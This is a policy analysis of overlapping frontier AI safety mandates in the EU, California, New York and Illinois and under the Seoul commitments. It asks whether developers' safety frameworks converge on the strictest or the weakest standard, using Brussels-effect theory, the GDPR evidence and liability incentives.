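# Do Overlapping Frontier AI Mandates Converge on the Strictest or the Weakest Standard?

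## The overlapping mandates and what each requires of a safety framework

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and since 2024 governments have placed several overlapping sets of safety rules on them. A model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offers worldwide can fall under both the European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Many of the same companies also made joint promises at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. All five mandates, counting the voluntary Seoul promises, call for the same kind of document, in which a company sets out how it deals with severe risks from its models. They differ in which risks the document must cover, how detailed it must be, who can read it and who checks it.

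When the rules for one product differ like this, its maker can meet the strictest version everywhere, which avoids running several systems side by side. Or it can write its main safety framework to the weakest version and handle the other requirements through local paperwork. But companies were publishing these frameworks before any statute required them, so the laws may be partly based on what companies already did. A match between law and practice would then be weak evidence that the mandates had pushed companies toward either the strictest or the weakest standard.

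A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each law has its own test for which companies qualify, but all of the tests rely mainly on the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step.

A safety framework is a document in which such a company states how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Usually, the company names a dangerous ability, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which it would treat a model as having that ability. It tests new models against the threshold and lists the safeguards it will put in place before releasing one that crosses it. California calls this document a "frontier AI framework" and the EU calls it a "Safety and Security Framework", but the two are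 much the same.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments have no compute threshold and apply to signatories' models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

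AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists what a safety framework should contain. The company should set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. It should also describe its mitigations, including security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model), and the procedure it will follow when a model reaches a threshold. Trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate", should have a say in setting the thresholds.

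The most direct clause covers cases where mitigation fails, and nothing in the three American statutes is as direct. According to the UK government announcement, the companies will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

The rest of the text is less strict. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the text doesn't list the risks a framework must cover. Signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, though they separately affirmed external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a current best practice. No regulator enforces any of this, and companies face no fine for breaking their commitments.

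### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European rules have a binding part and an optional one. The binding part is the AI Act, in particular the European Union's *Article 55*, which applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes that threshold as under review.

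The optional layer is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), which sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, but Meta did not. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and keeps a summary of the four laws, points out that a company outside the EU Code must still demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The framework as the EU Code specifies it therefore binds only signatories.

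That framework has the most demanding content of the five. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the risks that the Code names, it must define measurable tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and set out which mitigations each tier would trigger. It must also estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached, a forecast that no other mandate requires. The framework also covers the points during development that trigger lighter tests, whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead, who in the company is responsible for what, and how the company will update the document.

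The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

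Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond those on the list, drawing on examples that range from privacy and democratic processes to the environment and non-human welfare.

The Code contains a commitment similar to the Seoul promise to hold back. A signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for whatever its tests may have missed. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. The Code prescribes much more procedure than the Seoul promise, but under both, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

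The Code requires surprisingly little publication. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of the company confirming it. The company has to publish only a summary, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It doesn't have to publish even the summary if all of its models count as similarly safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

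Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models alongside their own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for models that are similarly safe or safer, and the second is for a company that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no adequately qualified evaluators. That company must then treat the lack of external testing as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

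The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026, and that providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change these dates. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that infringes the Act intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

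### The three American statutes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. The date 1 January 2027 also appears several times in the statute, which has caused some confusion. That date applies to reports and recommendations due from state agencies, not to the start of the companies' duty to have a framework.

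The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The safety framework requirement applies only to "large" developers, those whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which covers only incidents where a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of these ways: by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition omits manipulation. Read literally, it also omits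 a cyberattack that a human criminal directs with the model's help, which the EU Code's cyber offence category clearly covers.

Within that scope the developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. the use of national and international standards and industry best practices
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. mitigations
4. review of the assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
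5. the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updates to the framework
7. security for unreleased model weights
8. response to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight

The statute sets no minimum for any of these topics. A company could apparently cover topic five by writing that it makes little use of third parties.

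The Californian framework has force because the developer must publish it in full on its website and then comply with it. The developer may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Failing to comply with its own framework is a violation in itself, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

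New York's RAISE Act took a similar form after it was amended. The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025, and the amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions and ten topics almost word for word. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, cuts the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first.

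The framework duty itself differs in one respect. New York developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, which METR takes to mean a more detailed document than California's. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suspects that the change from California's "approaches" to New York's "handles" may make no practical difference, but does not discuss the words "in detail". Much will probably depend on the new office in the Department of Financial Services that implements the law. It can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York's demands could grow without new legislation.

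Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same core template. SB 315 covers the same ten topics in California's milder wording and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline and scale of penalties. Its one new requirement is a yearly audit.

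The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether the developer has met the law's framework and transparency requirements. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

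METR calls this audit procedural because the statute doesn't direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. This limits the audit's value as a check, since a company that commits to little in its framework can pass by doing only what it committed to.

In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contact details from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until 1 January 2028.

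All three state laws provide that their duties add to those under other laws. Each has a mechanism for accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of some or all of its own requirements, but none has one for compliance with the EU Code or another state's statute. A company with customers in all these places therefore has to meet each law's own requirements.

### The mandates side by side

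| Mandate | Covers | Framework must contain | Published | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Thresholds for intolerable risk, mitigations, steps at a threshold, promise not to develop or deploy if mitigation fails; no named risks | Framework, minus sensitive material | None compulsory; explain outsiders' role "if at all" | None | Agreed 21 May 2024; frameworks due by early 2025 |
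| EU AI Act with EU Code | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 FLOP) | Four named risks and any others found; risk tiers, mitigations for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities | Summary, where necessary; full text to the AI Office | External evaluators test models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 |
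| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | Ten topics, for CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, and loss of control | Whole framework, with justified redactions | None; describe use of third parties | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | As California, for models with a New York link | Same ten topics, "in detail" | As California | As California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
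| SB 315 (Illinois) | As California | Same ten topics | As California, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Yearly independent audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Framework and audit 1 January 2028; disclosure filing 1 January 2027 |

No mandate is the strictest on every requirement. The EU Code names more risks than the others and requires more analysis of each. California and the states that followed it require companies to publish the framework itself, while the Code requires at most a summary. Only Illinois requires an audit. Under the Seoul commitments and the Code, companies have promised to stop if they cannot reduce a model's risks far enough. The state laws contain no such rule, but if a company writes the promise into its California framework, the Attorney General can enforce it.

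On some points it is unclear what "stricter" means. The EU's AI Office reads the complete framework, but the public may never see it. Californians can read most of a framework, but no state agency automatically receives the redacted parts. Which transparency rule is tougher depends on whether one trusts an expert regulator or a large number of outside readers to catch problems. European evaluators test the model, while Illinois auditors examine the company's conduct, so neither outside check can replace the other.

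Penalties are easier to compare. For a company with worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.5 billion. (The €15 million alternative matters only below a turnover of €500 million.) California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so its Attorney General would have to establish 1,500 violations, each fined at the maximum, to reach the EU figure. On the scale that New York and Illinois use, it would take 501 violations, also fined at the maximum.

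These figures are maximums rather than forecasts. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of an infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step. The American state statutes do not explain how to count violations, so a company that repeatedly broke its framework could owe far more than $1 million. But an ordinary count seems unlikely to close a gap of 1,500 to one, so a company of this size has much more financial reason to worry about EU fines than about state ones. In serious cases, the AI Office can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

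### Two outcomes to test

The combined strictest standard takes the toughest requirement on each point from any of the mandates, and no single mandate requires all of it. A company that met it everywhere would write one framework covering the EU Code's four named risks, any others it found, and the autonomous crimes in the American definition. It would set measurable tiers and forecast when its models will reach them, cover all ten state topics in the detail New York requires, and choose its thresholds with the outside input that the Seoul commitments call for. It would publish the framework with only justified redactions and give the redacted parts to the AI Office. External evaluators would test its models, and an independent auditor would check its conduct every year. If the company could not reduce a risk enough, it would not build or release the model.

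The common minimum, meaning what every mandate requires, is thin. It consists of a document on severe risks that sets thresholds, ties mitigations to them, covers the security of model weights, assigns responsibility inside the company, provides for updates and gives some account of the role of outsiders. It includes no compulsory outside test or audit and no promise to stop, and it requires publishing at most a summary. It lists no specific risks because the Seoul commitments list none. The binding laws and the EU Code have three risks in common: CBRN weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own.

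A company subject to all of these laws cannot lawfully meet only the common minimum, because California's law by itself requires full publication. The company's worldwide document can follow that minimum only if the additional European or Illinois material goes in a separate document or a clause limited to one jurisdiction. Compliance with each law where it applies is therefore consistent with convergence on either the strictest or the weakest standard. Better evidence would come from companies doing things that no local rule requires, such as assessing manipulation in the framework published for California, publishing in full the text owed only to the AI Office, or paying for an independent audit before 2028.

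## The case that developers adopt the strictest rule everywhere

The idea that a company will follow its strictest rule everywhere, because one system can cost less than several, is older than AI regulation. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* traces it to the political scientist David Vogel, whose 1995 book *Trading Up* described the history of American car emissions rules. A 1970 law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, which it did. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to California's level and again let the state set stricter ones. By 1994 twelve eastern states wanted to adopt California's newer rules. Vogel called this pull toward stricter rules the California effect.

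Vogel argued, as Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, that companies that already had to meet a strict rule in one place had a reason to lobby for the same rule elsewhere, and that legislatures then changed the law. People often retell this as carmakers finding it cheaper to build one clean car than two different ones. Scholars call it a de jure effect when other governments copy a strict rule, and a de facto effect when companies follow it where no law makes them. Vogel's car example is mainly evidence for the de jure effect.

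The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the de facto version in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Josephson gives the example of a 1986 California ballot measure that requires warnings on products containing chemicals known to cause cancer or birth defects. A manufacturer could label only the goods bound for California, but it would have to predict how many it would sell there. Labelling everything can be cheaper, so shoppers in other states see warnings that their own laws don't require.

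Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen:

- market size: the market is too valuable for companies to abandon
- regulatory capacity: the government has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them
- strict rules: the government wants, and passes, tougher rules than others have
- targets that cannot easily move: companies can't escape by shifting the regulated thing to another country, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Liberia or Panama
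- non-divisibility: companies can't cheaply follow different rules in different markets

Non-divisibility can be legal, technical or economic. A merger is legally non-divisible because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a single government's veto stops it everywhere. In Bradford's technical example, Google could not tell with certainty which users counted as European, so it adjusted its data practices worldwide. The economic kind comes from economies of scale, as with the warning labels.

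### Level up, split or leave

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) splits the company's response into two decisions: whether to stay in the strict market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. A simplified version of the model uses only three quantities.

Let p be the yearly profit that the company would make in the strict market after paying to comply there. Applying the strict rule everywhere else costs a further c. This includes the extra compliance work and any sales lost because customers elsewhere preferred the old product, minus any sales gained because they prefer the new one. Keeping two versions costs d, which covers the duplicated work and the job of telling which customers should get which version. Compared with leaving the strict market, the options are worth:

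- level up: p − c
- split: p − d
- leave: 0

The company levels up if c is the smallest of c, d and p, splits if d is the smallest, and leaves if p is the smallest. The table applies this to a company with p = 400. The numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Invented duty | c | d | Level up | Split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change in training that users don't notice | 10 | 60 | 390 | 340 | Level up |
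| A detailed report for one regulator | 30 | 2 | 370 | 398 | Split |
| Removal of an ability that many customers pay for | 900 | 500 | −500 | −100 | Leave |

A real law contains many duties, and a company can treat each one differently. It chooses the cheaper of c and d for each duty, adds up the costs and leaves only if the total exceeds p. The first two duties in the table together cost 10 + 2 = 12, so the company would stay, following the strict training rule everywhere and the strict reporting rule only where required. The third duty would raise the total to 512, and the company would leave.

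So p determines whether the company stays in the market, but only c and d determine whether it levels up or splits. Companies may therefore give even a very large market its own version of anything that is cheap to separate.

Siegmann and Anderljung explain what makes c and d high or low for AI. If the two versions have to diverge early in development, such as when a rule governs the training data, the company may have to train two models, and d is high. If they can diverge late, d is low. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce the functions of its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

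The other cost, c, is low when most of the compliance work is done only once. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study for the European Commission that estimated a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. A company that has already built one for Europe saves little by not using it for its other products. But c is high when costs grow with the number of users, as they do for a company that employs human content moderators.

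### Forecasts from before the laws existed

When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, the AI Act was still a proposal. It was aimed mainly at "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, and the Commission's text had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They judged a de facto Brussels effect likely for parts of the Act. Risk management was among the likelier parts, because a company that sets up a new risk management system for Europe will often use it worldwide.

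They also described an indirect route. Tests done for Europe may reveal a fault that the company feels compelled to fix everywhere, especially if an American court might later ask what it knew. More speculatively, they added that a company might separate its products and risk teams to avoid this.

They thought an effect was likely in some cases for large models that other companies build products on, particularly if compliance meant changing how a company trains the model. They expected only a very weak effect from duties to tell users they are dealing with AI, because a company can show that notice only to European internet addresses. The effect would depend on customers elsewhere coming to see the notice as a sign of trustworthiness.

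Josephson estimated the chance that each of three kinds of law California might pass would produce a de facto California effect. The estimate for rules on training data was about 80 percent, because developers can't reliably remove Californians' data from an internet-sized collection. The estimate for risk-based rules like the EU's was also about 80 percent. For safety requirements triggered by the amount of computation used in training, it was only about 20 percent, partly because Josephson saw little public will to regulate large models and partly because a developer could offer a less-trained snapshot of the same model.

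California's SB 53 combines the last two kinds. The snapshot would do little to help a large company avoid the law, because the framework duty applies as soon as the company starts training a model above the threshold. That removes one of Josephson's reasons for pessimism. But neither forecast covered published safety frameworks, so both apply here only by analogy.

### The five conditions applied to frontier developers

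Market size is the easiest condition to satisfy. Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world AI market based on its share of world output, about 20 percent based on AI spending, and about 22 percent based on software sales. These figures are more than four years old, but developers would find it hard to give up even 15 percent of the market.

California had an economy of $3.6 trillion in early 2022, by Josephson's figures. According to Wharton's *SB 53*, 32 of the world's top 50 AI firms are also based there, so the state can regulate many developers because they are located in California as well as because they sell there. Bradford's theory doesn't require this second source of power. New York and Illinois each have less weight, though their laws follow the same template as California's.

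The condition of regulatory capacity is only partly met. The EU can impose very large fines, but its record in enforcing privacy law is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung count 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021, including one of €746 million against Amazon. But an Irish civil liberties group found that year that 98 percent of major cases referred to Ireland's regulator remained unresolved. The AI Office has had the power to fine for only a few months. California's penalties are too small. Josephson suggests that a fine can be as strong a threat as exclusion from the market if it exceeds the company's profit in the region, and $1 million per violation is far below a large developer's profit in California.

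The condition that rules be strict is also met, although no single government has the strictest rule on every point. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it unlikely that the United States would regulate more strictly than the EU. They have been right about Congress, but individual states have gone further than the EU on publication and audits. The theory still applies as long as the rules are compatible, and none of the duties described so far forbids what another requires. A company that adopted the strictest standard everywhere would have to combine the strictest rules from different governments.

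Relocating would do little to free a developer from the AI Act, which applies to models placed on the European market wherever the company has its offices or data centres. Wharton raises the possibility that companies will leave California if its rules become too burdensome, but a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply with the Act if it sold in Europe. Developers can more easily delay a European launch. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some suppliers to release products elsewhere first, or to skip Europe.

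The view depends on non-divisibility, which holds for some duties much better than for others. A thief who copies a model's weights from a server in Oregon has the same model that Europeans use, so a developer has to secure the weights everywhere to meet a European security requirement. A company that tests a model to comply with EU rules also knows the results when it decides whether to release the model in Brazil. Publication is also hard to divide, since anyone in the world can read a framework that California requires a developer to post on its website.

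The documents themselves are easy to divide. With some extra legal work, a company can write a chapter on harmful manipulation for the AI Office and leave it out of the Californian framework. Putting the chapter in both would let California's Attorney General enforce a commitment that only the EU had asked for. In the model's terms, d is small and c includes a legal risk.

The argument that developers adopt the strictest rule everywhere is therefore more convincing about what they do than about what they publish. A developer could run one set of tests and one security programme, both built to the strictest rule, and still describe them in several documents of different lengths. Its published frameworks would then understate how far it had raised its standards, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

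### Dunne's prediction and the privacy comparison

Two weeks after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) predicted that many frontier developers would likely follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Dunne compared this to how global companies followed the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), worldwide instead of running separate systems. Researchers have since measured how companies responded to the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, so the comparison can be checked.

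Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies when the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted compliant policies for all users. Most of those that updated their policies took steps to limit at least some of the new rights to Europe. Google and Facebook announced worldwide changes, but Frankenreiter calls them outliers in a summary for ProMarket. If hundreds of smaller services could treat Europeans and Americans differently, Google and Facebook presumably could too. Facebook made its announcement during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data, and may have cared more about its reputation than about the cost of running two systems.

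Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found more support for this case in *Filling the Void*. In their sample, 75 percent of firms used the same privacy policy for American and European visitors, and they consider their evidence consistent with the cost explanation that Frankenreiter doubts. The sample included 177 firms, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with the two scholars. A physical presence in the EU was the best predictor of whether a firm extended GDPR-style protection to Americans. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that in-house lawyers in Europe may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously.

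These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies used different samples and a company can publish one worldwide policy with a section that gives some rights only to European residents. Davis also warns that many policies for Americans still fall short of the GDPR, and that compliance is imperfect even in Europe.

The comparison suits frontier developers better than Frankenreiter's average website would suggest, because they are few, prominent and closely watched, as Google and Facebook were in 2018. Google is itself a frontier developer. Reputation could make c very small, or even negative if customers prefer a company that holds itself to the higher standard. But the privacy evidence gives at least as much reason to expect developers to publish one worldwide document with a European section as to make the same promises everywhere. Dunne's account, in which global companies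 simply complied everywhere, oversimplifies the history.

### The worldwide marking of Claude's output

The clearest recent case of a frontier developer applying a strict regional rule everywhere concerns watermarking rather than safety frameworks. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act began to require providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice on the subject in July. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, announced that future Claude models would mark the text they produce and that the company would apply the marking globally at launch.

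A language model often has several suitable next words and picks one at random. To watermark text, Anthropic replaces the ordinary source of randomness with a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage. The method works poorly on short texts, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

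No European rule required Anthropic to watermark Claude's text for everyone. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* notes that the AI Act doesn't reach a request sent to Claude from Singapore or São Paulo. Anthropic's stated reason was that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Part of the difficulty may be that a customer's location doesn't reliably show where the text will be read, since a firm in Singapore can use Claude to write for readers in Spain.

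This fits the model well. Anthropic says that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed, adds nothing to the price and showed no effect on quality in Anthropic's tests, so c is close to zero. Marking only European text would require a reliable way to separate it from other text, so d is high. The marking also works at the level of the AI model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the watermark appears whichever Claude product the text comes from, and covers supported models offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

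This case also corrects the 2022 forecast about transparency duties. Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind a visible notice, which a company can switch on for one region. A watermark embedded in the text is much harder to confine to one region, so its technical design mattered more than its being a transparency measure.

Still, this example involves only one company and a duty that costs it almost nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's other signatories, but signing doesn't commit them to marking output outside Europe. Anthropic also says it will keep evaluating other approaches. If it finds a cheap way to mark text only in Europe, d will fall and splitting may become the better choice. A safety framework is already easy to split, so the watermark is weak evidence about what developers will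 write in their frameworks.

### If the prediction is right, is it welcome?

Some critics agree that strict rules spread this way and object to it. Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, written about an earlier California bill, criticizes one state's ability to set policy for the whole country. Ohio voters don't elect California's legislators, yet those legislators' choices may shape the products they get. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) makes the same complaint about Europe, whose rules spread to people who had no democratic say in them.

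Frankenreiter argues that when a company applies the stricter rule everywhere only to avoid the cost of two versions, it may do so in places where both it and its customers would be better off under the local rule. Bad rules can also spread this way. If separating markets costs enough, a government that demands censorship could export it to other countries.

The reply is that California leaves the rest of the country free to choose otherwise. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 as filling a gap left by Congress, and see its deference to federal incident reporting as a model for aligning state and federal oversight. Congress could displace state AI laws altogether, though Dunne notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have done so. Without a federal law, Ohioans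 would mostly be relying on whatever the companies chose to do, and they don't elect the companies either. Frankenreiter also accepts that the economic objection does not apply when a company adopts the stricter standard everywhere because it expects customers elsewhere to value the stricter product.

That is a reasonable answer for Americans, whose national legislature can overrule California. It is much weaker for people in small countries outside the EU. Their parliaments can pass different rules, but a company has little reason to pay to build a separate version for a small market.

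## The case that developers write to the weakest rule

The opposite prediction, that competition drags rules down to the weakest version on offer, comes from an American argument about company charters. A company can incorporate in any US state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In the 1890s New Jersey attracted many large companies with a permissive law. When it tightened the law in 1913, Delaware took over much of the incorporation business and its fees. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states competing for those fees had given up protections for shareholders, and called this a race for the bottom. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them, so managers have a reason to choose a state with good law.

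The theory applies to frontier developers only if they can choose their law without giving up customers, and they mostly can't. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware companies, but that doesn't exempt them from the AI Act or SB 53. Governments would also have to gain from offering laxer rules. California has an interest in keeping AI companies in the state, but moving elsewhere would not free them from the European rules.

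In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Developers could then have picked whichever was easier without leaving any market. This would not always have meant a weaker standard, since the EU Code is demanding, but a federal agreement might have required much less. California did not include this option in SB 53.

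A better argument for this view is that a developer writes most of its own rule under SB 53, so the weakest rule available is the weakest one it is willing to publish. This argument doesn't depend on developers choosing between governments.

### How a precise promise creates a liability

A developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own framework. This differs from the law's other violations because the developer decides what would count as breaking the framework. A developer that promises more in its framework therefore gives the Attorney General more to enforce.

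Under the Seoul commitments, a company could publish an exact threshold in 2024, get credit for being precise, and face only criticism if it later ignored the threshold. Breaking the same promise has been illegal in California since 1 January 2026, but the law doesn't require anyone to make it.

Suppose a company's framework promises, "We will not release a model that scores above 60 percent on our biological weapons test until outside experts have spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards." The company's lawyers suggest replacing this with "Before releasing a model with significant biological capabilities, we ensure that its safeguards are appropriate to the risk." The table compares what the Attorney General could prove under each version if the company released the model.

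| What the company did before release | Numerical promise | General promise |
|---|---|---|
| Model scored 64 percent; experts tested safeguards for 120 hours | Breach, which the test result and the time records prove | Hard to prove; experts would disagree about whether the safeguards were "appropriate" |
| Model scored 64 percent; nobody tested safeguards | Breach, which the same records prove | Possible breach, especially if staff had called the capabilities significant |
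| Model scored 58 percent; nobody tested safeguards | No breach | Possible breach, on the same evidence |

The first row shows why a lawyer might prefer the general version. Falling 80 hours short violates the numerical promise, but under the general one it is a matter for experts to dispute. The third row shows an advantage of the number. A company that stays below a numerical threshold knows it has kept its promise, but a word like "appropriate" lets a court decide afterwards what the company should have done.

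A cautious lawyer might therefore go further and suggest, "We consider a range of evidence, including test results, when deciding whether a model needs additional safeguards." This describes how the company decides without committing it to any result. In all three cases, the Attorney General would have to show that the company considered no such evidence. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and this sentence arguably does that. Companies have the most reason to protect their own discretion, and vague wording is only one way to do that.

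The strength of this incentive depends on what a breach costs. The expected legal cost of a promise is the chance that the company breaks it, times the chance that the state proves the breach, times the cost of losing. Suppose the company has a 10 percent chance of breaking the numerical promise and the state has an 80 percent chance of proving it, while for the general promise those chances are 5 percent and 10 percent. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation. At that maximum, the expected costs are $80,000 and $5,000, and no large developer would rewrite its safety policy to save the $75,000 difference.

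But if losing also meant a court order, a delayed release and lost contracts worth $200 million in total, the expected costs would be $16 million and $1 million. The argument therefore depends much more on these other costs than on the fine. It also depends on rivals, because a company that delays a model to keep an exact promise may lose customers to one whose framework lets it proceed. Each company therefore has a reason not to make the most precise promises.

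The law also makes it easy for companies to withdraw a promise, because they have 30 days to publish a changed framework. A developer could apparently drop a threshold, release the model that would have crossed it, and publish the change a few weeks later. It would still have to summarise the steps it took under the framework in the separate transparency report due when it releases a new model. Because promises are easy to withdraw, precise ones are less risky to write but also less useful to everyone else. The lower risk weakens the case that SB 53 pushes companies towards vague promises.

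### The critique that nobody checks

In a November 2025 critique, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called SB 53 a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a model for a federal law. Its main complaint was that SB 53 has no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and ARI expected the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

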